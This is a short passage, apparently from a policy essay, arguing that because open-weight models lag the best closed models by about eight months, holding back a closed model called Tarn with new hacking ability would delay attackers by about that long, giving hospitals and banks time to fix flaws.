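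Open models also limit what halting a closed one can achieve. In May, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best models. If open-weight models stay about that far behind, keeping Tarn's new hacking ability off the market would delay attackers by about the same time. Hospitals and banks could use the delay to repair their software if Tarn's developer, or someone else with the model, told them which flaws it had found.
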